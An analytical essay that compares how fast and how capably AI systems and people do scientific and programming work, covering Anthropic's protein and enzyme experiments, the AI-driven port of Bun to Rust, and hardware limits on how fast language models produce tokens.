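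This is a reasonable bet against a general system that does everything itself, but a system that calls narrow tools has the same programs as the other side. The bet also leaves open who or what sends each request to the right one of the 1,000 networks and combines the answers. A person doing this may well be the slowest part of the arrangement, while a program doing it needs much of the generality that the bet was supposed to make unnecessary.

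The same essay claims that a network with frozen parameters can't carry out a multi-stage plan because it can't track which steps it has completed. Language models avoid this problem because the surrounding software keeps a record of earlier steps in their context.

### What a good tool does to the gap between its users

Laura Luebbert and her team measured how much a narrow program helps a general AI system. They wrote 120 realistic requests for records from a public biological database and checked the right answers by hand. When six AI systems had to work out for themselves how to access the database, their mean accuracies ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. The systems were also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106, 15 and 5 records when given the same request three times in identical words. The right number was 266.

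The team then gave the systems a program built for this kind of retrieval. Every system scored above 90%, the best reached 99.7%, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. The systems no longer had to find a route through several badly matched interfaces and only had to turn an English request into the right settings. So the user's skill, which mattered a great deal with poor tools, mattered much less with good ones.

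Luebbert's team didn't test people with the same program, but on this task a person could have been at most 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the best AI system. The two might still differ greatly in how long they take and how many requests they can handle. Luebbert expects that models may soon manage without such a program, but thinks it would often remain cheaper and easier to audit than an agent that works out the retrieval afresh each time.

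Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to comparing a person with a general AI, though the two had different tools. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, one of its language models, the raw instrument files from one routine quality-control sample. Claude didn't have the manufacturer's software, so it had to work out one undocumented file format. It measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the contract laboratory's figure was 96.33%. That analysis took 19 minutes. A second analysis, of a spectrum used to confirm the compound's structure, took 23 minutes.

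Anthropic says that a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for such a sample. But the laboratory's own records, which Anthropic also reports, show about two minutes of hands-on processing per spectrum. By that measure, a chemist with the specialist program spent less than a tenth of the time that Claude needed without it. However, Claude's time included writing a report, while the laboratory's report arrived much later, four days after the first measurement. Most of the four days was probably waiting, since the laboratory analyses molecules one at a time and does other work in between. The experiment covered only one sample and did not test a general system with the manufacturer's software.

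It does include a small example of a system noticing its own mistake. Claude first reported that a follow-up test had removed four peaks from the spectrum. It then checked this result and found that only two had disappeared, which matched the laboratory operator's reading.

### Protein design

The same publication reports a much larger experiment on designing binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in this way. Specialist programs can already propose and rank binders, but experts usually need days or weeks to run these programs and combine their output. Anthropic had two of its models do that job for 15 targets, and two outside firms then made the designed proteins and tested them in the laboratory.

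| Who ran the programs | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time in 24-hour sessions | 35.1% |
| Typical campaigns today, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |

Altogether, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. An earlier open competition for one of those targets drew 245 entries, of which 3.7% bound. On the same target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, and its top-ranked design beat the competition's winner.

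People chose the targets and wrote the instructions, which were about 30,000 tokens long, or roughly 22,000 words. Once the work began, staff approved requests for network access, kept the machines running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific guidance. The models made most of the choices about which tools to use and how to combine them, though the people who wrote the instructions had presumably framed part of the problem in advance.

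Anthropic didn't give a human specialist the same manual, programs and computing budget. The 10–15% comes from a public collection of other people's designs, while the single 48-hour session could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running nonstop. A specialist with that budget might have stayed at 15% or matched the models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the user from that of the budget. The saving in expert time is more convincing, because the models ran for one or two days with hardly any supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that the headline figures are the company's own, although the company didn't run the laboratory tests.

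The general AI did not do equally well against every target. Opus 4.8 succeeded against one difficult target where Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Against another target, the laboratories confirmed none of the 90 designs as binders.

Anthropic expects the models to do better still if expert designers guide them and comment on intermediate results, but the experiment did not test this. Such a result would be the opposite of what happened in advanced chess, but it would fit the same inequality. Between 65 and 77 of every 100 designs in these runs failed, so a human checker would have many errors to catch. It is unclear whether people can recognise a bad design before the laboratory tests it.

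### The enzyme that two groups found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that Claude made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents searched a huge genetic database in parallel for about 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed those to 20. An agent noticed a regular series of repeats in the DNA beside the gene for one of the 20. The pattern looked somewhat like CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the new system does.

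In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that conventional search programs sort genes by features chosen in advance, so they miss any other kind of anomaly. A human expert can spot such anomalies but can't read through billions of sequences. Session transcripts indicate that Claude recognised the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. If so, the general model contributed by noticing something that no program in the search had instructions to look for.

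The agents finished sooner because there were so many of them. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Three months of full-time work is roughly 500 hours, while 950 agents running for 21 hours add up to about 20,000 hours. An hour of one agent's time therefore achieved much less than an hour of a scientist's, perhaps because the agents spent some of that time waiting for other programs, or because they looked at far more material than a scientist would.

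A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which first ran in The New York Times, that he came across the enzymes in 2022. In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent application that included the enzymes and listed him as a co-inventor. His group identified the associated RNA repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but hadn't published the finding. The group had also used Claude regularly for the past three years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with it.

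Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He told CNN, as Scripps News reported, that he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, no established evidence shows that Anthropic used his unpublished results, and Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had already identified the enzyme. The company claims credit only for connecting the enzyme with the repeats.

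Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, supplied five examples and wrote a prompt, but they haven't disclosed its exact wording. They then analysed the finding and did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the agents are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit, because they had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

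The Copenhagen group is an accidental and very imperfect control. Its members used ordinary research software and, for most of the time, a language model as an assistant, and by their account they recognised the system first. But they weren't racing anyone, so the years they spent don't measure how fast people could have done it. A proper comparison would give a second team of biologists the same database, five examples and search programs, but no agents. To test for a leak, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his findings. If that model also found the repeats, his data could not have been the reason. If it failed, that might be because older models are weaker.

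## How fast do today's general systems think, compared with people?

Anthropic's search for unusual enzymes took less than a day largely because about 950 agents worked on it at once, so the search time doesn't show how fast each agent was thinking. People often try to estimate thinking speed by comparing hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the clock in an ordinary processor ticks about two billion times a second. This is the ratio of ten million in Bostrom's book, but it doesn't show that a machine thinks ten million times faster than a person.

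This doesn't follow, because a single piece of thinking takes many firings or ticks, and the ratio doesn't account for how many. A person needs about 300 milliseconds to react to something they see, and in that time a neuron at its peak rate could fire 60 times.

### From clock ticks to tokens

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked out how fast language models think. He had often met people who assumed that a processor's clock rate was the speed at which an AI thinks. In the comments, he attributes this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who he says used it in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

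Erdil's figures are for Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020 that several newer generations have since overtaken. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which combines tables of numbers. On an A100, even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, because the memory delays add up and each job takes time to start. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds.

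The model can't do all these multiplications at the same time, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Erdil assumes a model of about 100 layers with two multiplications in each, one after the other. One forward pass then takes

$$100 \times 2 \times 100\ \mu\text{s} = 20\ \text{ms},$$

so the model produces 50 tokens a second, and each token takes about 28 million clock ticks.

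This rough estimate leaves out other delays and assumes a design that runs two parts of each layer side by side, which roughly halves the chain. The 100 microseconds apply only if the operator wants to keep the chip busy. Leaving most of it idle could produce each token sooner, at a higher price. The chip can also work on many other customers' requests within the same 20 milliseconds, but this raises only its throughput.

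One commenter under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips, made a similar estimate for the brain. Of the 300 milliseconds in a quick reaction, signals spend more than 100 travelling along nerves. The rest leaves time for a chain of about 187 neurons, if each takes a millisecond. That is nearly as long as the chain of 200 multiplications in Erdil's forward pass, which takes about a tenth of the time. The comparison is crude, because at 200 firings a second the chain would have only 37 neurons, and nobody knows whether a layer of a model does as much as a layer of neurons. Still, counting steps on both sides gives the model a speed advantage of roughly ten times, compared with the ten million times suggested by clock rates.

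### Faster at what?

Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than people. He based this partly on the total amount of computation. He puts the brain at about $10^{15}$ operations a second and a forward pass at $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ operations, so a brain has enough capacity to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. One commenter objected that the brain figure estimates what a computer would need to simulate a brain neuron by neuron, not the computation a person can use. No one can run a language model on spare neurons, and a shopkeeper whose brain does $10^{15}$ operations a second still uses a calculator to multiply 4,729 by 86. The objection seems right to me as far as speed goes, because we can't tell from a brain's capacity how long a person takes to do anything.

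The same commenter pointed out that 50 tokens a second is already very fast by human standards. It comes to about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, which the commenter put at easily 100 times what a developer usually writes. Erdil was more cautious. He compared a quick typist's one word a second, perhaps, with the model's 20 or so, and noted that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Because the lead varies so much between tasks, he saw no basis for a general claim that AI does everything "far far faster".

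Another commenter suggested comparing the speed of AI systems and people only on tasks that both can do, preferably the harder ones, because speed has no meaning for a task a system can't do. By this standard, the commenter estimated that the language models of the time worked at 10 to 100 times human speed. The standard is good because anyone can apply it by timing the tasks, but the result depends heavily on which tasks one picks.

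Erdil replied that speed tends to fall as systems become more general. A calculator does one simple job extremely quickly, but a system that handles more kinds of work, or harder work, needs more computation for each step. GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than its predecessor GPT-3.5, yet Erdil thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any fairly difficult task, because it made more progress with each token. If he is right, a 20-fold speed advantage in writing ordinary text is weak evidence about the advantage a more general system would have in research or management.

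Erdil doesn't deny that such a lead could come. One commenter expected that an AI would someday do every part of founding a company 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, except where it has to wait for other people. Amodei gives the same range for powerful AI. Erdil thought something like the commenter's prediction might turn out to be true, but because of higher throughput or better software rather than lower latency.

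The commenters also looked for a task that machines had done as well as the best people, only more slowly. Erdil's example was chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but needed a supercomputer. A program on a home computer could have reached the same level only with orders of magnitude more time than its human opponent. Another commenter added that people made better use of extra time than programs did. In correspondence chess, where a player may think about a move for days, people could follow the few important lines very deeply, while programs spread their computation over a huge number of positions. A program of that period could beat a person in a quick game but lose to the same person in a correspondence game.

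### Speeds measured in late 2026

The firm Artificial Analysis measures how fast AI companies' models respond and combines their results on a set of difficult tests into a single score. These figures come from its *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Score | Tokens per second | Wait before the answer begins |
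|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 89 | 152 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | 94 | 627 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 67 | 348 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 55 | 139 | 452 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 52 | 51 | 8 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | 50 | 3 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 235 | 280 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12 | 402 | 7 s |

Most of the leading models wrote between 50 and 140 tokens a second, which is one to three times Erdil's estimate for a chip from 2020. Chips have improved a great deal since then, so companies presumably used most of the improvement to run better models and serve more customers. Two much faster models, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, reached 1,581 and 1,178 tokens a second, though neither had a score.

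The table gives Erdil's trade-off some support, since its two fastest models also have the lowest scores. But the relation is loose. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote about twice as many tokens a second as GPT-6 Astra and scored almost as well.

The last column matters more for anyone waiting for an answer. Today's models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they begin the answer. If Claude Opus 5.5 wrote at 94 tokens a second throughout its 627-second wait, it produced about 59,000 tokens of reasoning. That is about 44,000 words, which would take a person reading 300 words a minute almost two and a half hours to read. Extra reasoning also improves scores less and less. Going from medium to maximum effort made the wait for GPT-6 Astra 43 times longer and raised its score by five points.

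Customers can pay for more speed. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for programmers, fast mode runs the same model with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens a second and no change in its abilities. At that maximum, Claude Opus 5.5 would produce 235 tokens a second, and the wait would shrink from 627 seconds to about 250. The 59,000 tokens would cost about $2.40. Fast mode does little to shorten the wait before the first token, so short replies gain less from it.

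Models that write equally fast can also take very different amounts of time to finish a task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied for the highest score. At maximum effort, Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. Both wrote about 70 tokens a second in the November measurements, so Astra would spend less than 7 minutes writing per task and Fable nearly 19.

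By late November, Artificial Analysis was also listing minutes per task. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65, and took 41.5 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 in 14.1 minutes. MiMo-V2.6-Flash took longer than either, 51.4 minutes, but scored 27. Artificial Analysis estimates these times by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed, rather than timing the runs.

### Timing people and machines on the same task

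Unlike these measurements, RE-Bench compares AI systems with people. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, released it in 2024. Human experts and AI agents worked on the same problems in AI research engineering under the same time limits. The agents did better than the experts under short limits but worse under long ones. Having a long time to think gave the correspondence chess players the same advantage over the programs of their day. But the agents in RE-Bench ran on models that are now two years old, so we can't use its results to determine how much time people need to overtake today's agents, or whether they still can.

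METR is better known for its "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, although journalists sometimes treat it as a measure of speed. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. The hours in the result are how long the task takes people, not the model. Two models could both have a time horizon of four hours even if one finished a typical four-hour task in six minutes and the other took ten hours. A rising time horizon means that models can do longer tasks, but they may also take more time over each one.

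On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI estimates that its GPT-6 Astra model took about 40 minutes of elapsed time per task and its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 minutes. Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%, so the newer model did better in 47% less time, which goes against Erdil's rule that more capable systems are slower. These figures compare only the two models, and a person who knows the programs might be faster or slower than both.

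Comparisons of a model's elapsed time with a person's have given widely varying results. Claude's purity analysis, for example, took less time than Anthropic estimated a chemist would need, but far more than the hands-on time in the laboratory's own records.

### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026) is the most detailed account from that year of a large job done by AI agents. Jarred Sumner, who wrote it, created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. He describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge,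 but he gives enough numbers for others to check some of his claims.

The job was unusually well suited to agents because the old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Sumner used about 50 workflows, automated loops in which one agent writes code, at least two others look for faults, and another corrects them. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or 64 agents in total.

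Finishing a year's work in 11 days is a 33-fold reduction in elapsed time, but only part of it came from the speed of each agent. The project used 690 million output tokens. At 60 tokens a second, about the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.1, a single agent writing without a break would have needed 133 days. That would still have been 2.7 times as fast as the three engineers. Running many agents in parallel accounts for the remaining factor of 12.

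Even the 2.7 is due in large part to the agent working around the clock. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours between them in a year, and the lone agent would work about 3,200 hours in 133 days. Per hour of work, it would be roughly twice as fast as one engineer. This figure is very rough because it depends on Sumner's guess about the engineers. It also leaves out the time the agent would spend waiting for compilers and tests, which makes the agent look faster than it would be. On the other hand, a lone agent might have needed fewer tokens, because no other agents would have got in its way.

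A twofold lead is much smaller than the 20-fold lead in typing speed or the commenter's 100-fold lead in lines of code, mostly because so few of the tokens were finished code. By July the Rust version had about 780,000 lines. At the commenter's rate of ten tokens a line, that is 7.8 million tokens, or about 1% of the project's output. The other 99% presumably went on reasoning, reviews, corrections and discarded attempts. Human programmers also spend most of their day on something other than typing. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or some 1,200 lines an hour for each of the 64 agents, rather than 18,000.

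The agents also spent a good deal of time not writing. The 690 million tokens they wrote over 11 days average 726 a second, or about 11 a second for each of 64 agents. That is less than a fifth of what one agent can write, partly because fewer than 64 were running some of the time and partly because some were waiting. Sumner reports that one slow file search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and that some tests took more than a minute each. Early on, the agents also disrupted each other's work by running commands that set aside or wiped out changes in their shared folder. He solved this by banning the commands, but the work then went too slowly, so he divided the agents among four separate copies of the code.

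Parallel work helped most where the job split easily into files. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first complete version in about two days, but none of it worked. Before they could run any tests, they spent about another 12 hours fixing compiler errors, which Sumner counted at about 16,000. Even if writing this version had taken no time, the project would still have lasted about nine days.

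In the later stages, there was less work for the agents to do in parallel. Two days after the first full run of the tests on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Getting every test to pass on Linux took another day and a half, and with so few files left to fix, most of the 64 agents would have had nothing to work on.

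## How much faster could a single line of thought run on other hardware?

In its last stages, the port of Bun could have gone faster only if each agent had worked faster. For a language model, that means producing each token in less time. That time goes to reading the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory, doing arithmetic with them, and passing intermediate results between chips. The arithmetic rarely limits the speed.

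### Where the milliseconds go

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, or 100 GB in total, and uses all of them for every token. The processor can hold only a tiny part of the weights at once, so it has to read all 100 GB from memory again for each token. On a chip that reads 8 TB a second from its memory, that takes 12.5 milliseconds, which limits the model to 80 tokens a second.

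Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, assumes that a modern AI chip can do 2.25 million billion operations a second. At that rate the arithmetic takes 0.09 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units spend more than 99% of their time waiting for memory. Operators fill this time with other customers' requests. In the time the chip takes to read a weight, it could use that weight for about 140 customers, so it is much easier to serve more customers at once than to speed up a single line of thought.

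If eight chips share the weights, each reads an eighth of them, and the limit rises to 640 tokens a second. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and they wait while they do. Davies and colleagues put this into a simple formula:

$$t_{\text{token}} = \max(t_{\text{arithmetic}},\ t_{\text{memory}}) + t_{\text{exchange}}.$$

They assume three exchanges per layer, which makes 300 for a model with 100 layers. Each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a large one. Those are ambitious figures. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, one standard type of exchange takes at least 30 microseconds on a common eight-chip Nvidia machine. The choice makes an enormous difference to the example:

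| Chips | Delay per exchange | Reading weights | Waiting for exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 12.5 ms | none | 80 |
| 8 | 0.2 µs | 1.56 ms | 0.06 ms | 616 |
| 8 | 30 µs | 1.56 ms | 9 ms | 95 |
| 128 | 1.5 µs | 0.10 ms | 0.45 ms | 1,826 |

With the slow exchange, seven extra chips make the model only 18% faster.

Real models complicate this in two ways. First, a model also has to read its stored record of the conversation so far. For Llama-405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, Davies and colleagues put this record at 15.75 GB for one user with 64,000 tokens of context. Customers can share the weights, but each needs a separate record, so long conversations slow everyone down.

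The other complication is that many large models use only some of their weights for each token. They divide most of the weights among "experts" and send each token to a few of them. If each token needs one expert in 16, the chips read only a sixteenth of the expert weights for a single customer's token. With 32 customers at once, they read about 87%, because different tokens need different experts. The chips that hold the popular experts also finish late, so the others have to wait. *FLINT* (2026), a design for AI hardware with much larger memories, identifies this imbalance as the main reason that chips in large groups wait for each other.

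### Trading customers for speed

An operator can make each line of thought faster by serving fewer customers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, worked out the trade-off in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). If each chip holds a square block of weights, $m$ by $m$, and processes $b$ customers' tokens at once, its arithmetic grows with $m^2b$, while the data it has to move grows with $m^2$ and $mb$. Halving both $m$ and $b$ cuts the data to a quarter and the arithmetic to an eighth. Moving the data is then the bottleneck, so each step takes a quarter of the time.

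The model now runs on four times as many chips and serves half as many customers, each at four times the speed, so each chip does half as much useful work. In general, giving up a factor of $k$ in throughput per chip makes each line of thought $k^2$ times faster.

Steinhardt applied this rule in a 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like*. His median guess was that language models in 2030 would produce words at five times the speed of human thought, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. Setting $k = 5$ would raise the median speed to 125 times that of human thought and cut throughput fivefold. Eight hours of human thinking would then take the model less than four minutes.

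According to the forecast, an organisation able to run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed could instead run 360,000 at 125 times. The 360,000 figure seems to be a mistake. By the rule, one copy at the higher speed replaces $k^3$, or 125, of the slower ones, which leaves 14,400. That is still a large number of copies, but it is one twenty-fifth of the forecast's figure.

The estimate of human thinking speed is also uncertain. Steinhardt uses 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, partly because reading and listening speeds are close to that. But his source for thinking speed gives two figures: about 380 words a minute for the flashes of words in which people appear to think, and about 4,200 if those flashes are expanded into full sentences. At 4,200 words a minute, the fivefold advantage becomes a disadvantage of more than two to one, and the 125-fold advantage falls to 11-fold. At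 380, the leading models of November 2026, which write 50 to 140 tokens a second, already run at 6 to 17 times human speed, which is above the median forecast for 2030.

Operators seem to make this trade in practice. According to a comment under the forecast, one version of GPT-4 wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release but only 1,200 later. A likely explanation is that more customers were sharing the hardware, though the comment doesn't establish this.

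The rule stops working when the delays between chips, which don't shrink with $k$, take up much of the time. Steinhardt notes this but leaves the delays out of his analysis. He estimates that one matrix multiplication, spread efficiently over a cluster of A100 chips, takes 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, including about 1.5 microseconds of delay. On those figures, $k = 5$ would shrink the other 3 microseconds to 0.12 but leave the delay unchanged, making the multiplication less than three times as fast rather than 25 times as fast.

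The rule gives a much larger speedup when the model starts out slow. A model that writes 42 tokens a second, five times Steinhardt's figure for human speed, spends about 150 microseconds on each of 160 multiplications per token. If the delay stayed at 1.5 microseconds, $k = 5$ would make the model about 20 times faster. But the model would also need 25 times as many chips, and messages take longer to pass between more chips.

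### What the limit studies found

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the full study behind Epoch AI's summary, includes this growing delay. In his simplest version, $N$ chips produce a token in

$$t_{\text{token}} = 2\,L\,r\,t_{\text{hop}}\,(\sqrt{N} - 1) + \frac{W}{N B},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $r$ the number of exchanges in each, $t_{\text{hop}}$ the time a message takes between neighbouring chips, $W$ the size of the weights in bytes and $B$ the speed of one chip's memory. More chips shorten the second term and lengthen the first. So every model has a number of chips at which it runs fastest, and beyond that number, more chips slow it down even for a customer willing to pay any price.

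With four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, Erdil gets these limits for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022:

| Model | Best number of chips | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 173 | 56 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |

In 2024, the fastest company serving the two Llama models on Nvidia chips reached about 400 tokens a second on one (41% of the formula's limit) and 150 on the other (64%). That is good agreement for a formula that ignores the conversation record and assumes the network can carry any amount of data at once.

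For large models, the shortest possible time is roughly

$$t_{\min} \approx 3\,(L\,r\,t_{\text{hop}})^{2/3} \left(\frac{W}{B}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Making memory eight times faster therefore only doubles the speed, while making hops eight times faster quadruples it. Erdil concludes that delays between chips limit fast models more than memory does, contrary to the impression people get from running a model on a single chip at home. He also finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast.

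Davies and colleagues calculate a limit of about 2,100 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight Llama on 128 chips, nine times Erdil's limit. They assume more capable chips and weights half as large, but the main reason for the difference is that they allow 1.5 microseconds for a complete exchange among many chips, while Erdil's formula gives about 8 microseconds for 26 chips. They take their delays from fast connections that engineers have demonstrated in other kinds of hardware, and they leave out the time that software adds, so their figures are better read as a target for engineers than as a forecast of the speeds customers will get.

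Llama-405B's calculated speed is 86 tokens a second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so 16 times as many chips make it nine times as fast. Newer kinds of memory and very large chips could raise the speed of large models to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second, even with 128,000 tokens of context. According to the same analysis, developers would need smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms to reach 10,000.

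They also show that an operator gives up almost all the throughput to gain the last few percent of speed. For the 70-billion-weight model with a short context, slowing each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second increases the work done per watt nearly thirtyfold. Near the limit, the trade between speed and throughput is therefore much worse than Steinhardt's rule suggests.

### Faster chips

Most AI chips keep the weights in stacks of memory beside the processor. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras keep them in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster to read but holds much less. In the Nvidia study, a chip of this kind reads 117 TB a second but stores only half a gigabyte, so a 100 GB model would need about 200 of them.

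Wafer-scale chips ease the problem. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras makes most of the wafer into a single chip, so messages stay on the silicon instead of passing through cables and switches. The wafer that Davies and colleagues model holds 11 GB of data, can read 2,250 TB a second, and completes an exchange in as little as 0.8 microseconds.

Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama at 1,500 tokens a second in a benchmark reproduced in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), an essay on Gwern's website. This is more than six times Erdil's limit for a model of the same size on H100 chips. It also fits the rule of thumb in mlechner's blog post *The Economics of LLM Inference* that such hardware is often 5 to 10 times as fast as an H100 running the same model. The post adds that the hardware costs more and that moving a model onto it takes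 extra engineering.

A chip designer can also build the weights into the circuits, so the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. The start-up Taalas announced such a chip in early 2026 and claimed about 17,000 tokens a second for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model is tiny by current standards, and the company concedes that it compressed the weights enough to lose some quality. The chip's owner also can't load a better model when one comes out, which is a serious drawback while the best models are surpassed within a few months.

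Gwern's essay also lists changes that might combine into a larger speedup. Developers could shorten the model's reasoning, merge layers, run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best, or design programming languages that need fewer tokens. Engineers could then build the resulting model directly from logic gates and run it at 100 GHz in a pool of coolant. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if a programming task that takes 1,500 milliseconds on Cerebras's hardware eventually took 10 milliseconds. This 150-fold speedup is a guess. Nobody has combined these changes, and some overlap, since merging layers helps less once most of them have been removed.

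### Writing several tokens at once

Developers can also get more than one token from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. It keeps the tokens before the first wrong one, which it replaces. Checking five positions takes hardly longer than producing one token, because the chip reads the weights once either way and has spare computing capacity.

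If the large model accepts each guess with probability $a$, independently, and the small model guesses $n$ tokens ahead, one pass yields on average

$$\frac{1 - a^{\,n+1}}{1 - a}$$

tokens. With $a = 0.8$ and four guesses, that is 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, the net gain is about 2.4-fold. Epoch AI reports gains of up to a doubling, with no increase in cost and no loss of quality. Quality stays the same because the method accepts and replaces guesses in a way that preserves the large model's own probabilities. But the gain depends on how predictable the text is. It is large for routine code and probably small at the points where the model has something difficult to work out.

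Diffusion language models start with blank or random tokens and revise them all at once in repeated passes, instead of writing from left to right. If 1,000 tokens need 50 passes instead of 1,000, the model can be up to 20 times faster, although each pass takes more computation. Google reported 1,479 tokens a second for its experimental Gemini Diffusion in May 2025. The model did about as well at programming as Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but answered 40.4% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 56.5% for Flash-Lite. Mercury 2.5, one of the two fastest models in the November measurements, belongs to another family of diffusion models.

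Speculative decoding makes a model modestly faster without reducing the quality of its output. Diffusion offers a much larger speedup but lowers quality by an amount that varies by subject. Neither has yet made a leading model ten times faster.

### Could the first general systems be slow?

Developers may use better hardware to build a larger model, let it reason for longer, or have it explore several lines of reasoning and compare them, rather than to make it faster. If the first system with general ability needs all of these, it may be slower than a person.

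If a developer took a model that writes 70 tokens a second and made it a hundred times larger, Erdil's square-root rule implies that it would write 7 tokens a second on the same hardware. Steinhardt's measurements of a family of small open models suggest between 4 and 5. Both speeds are below the 8 tokens a second that Steinhardt takes as the speed of human thought. More reasoning would slow the model further. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more training by trial and error doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into a single forward pass.

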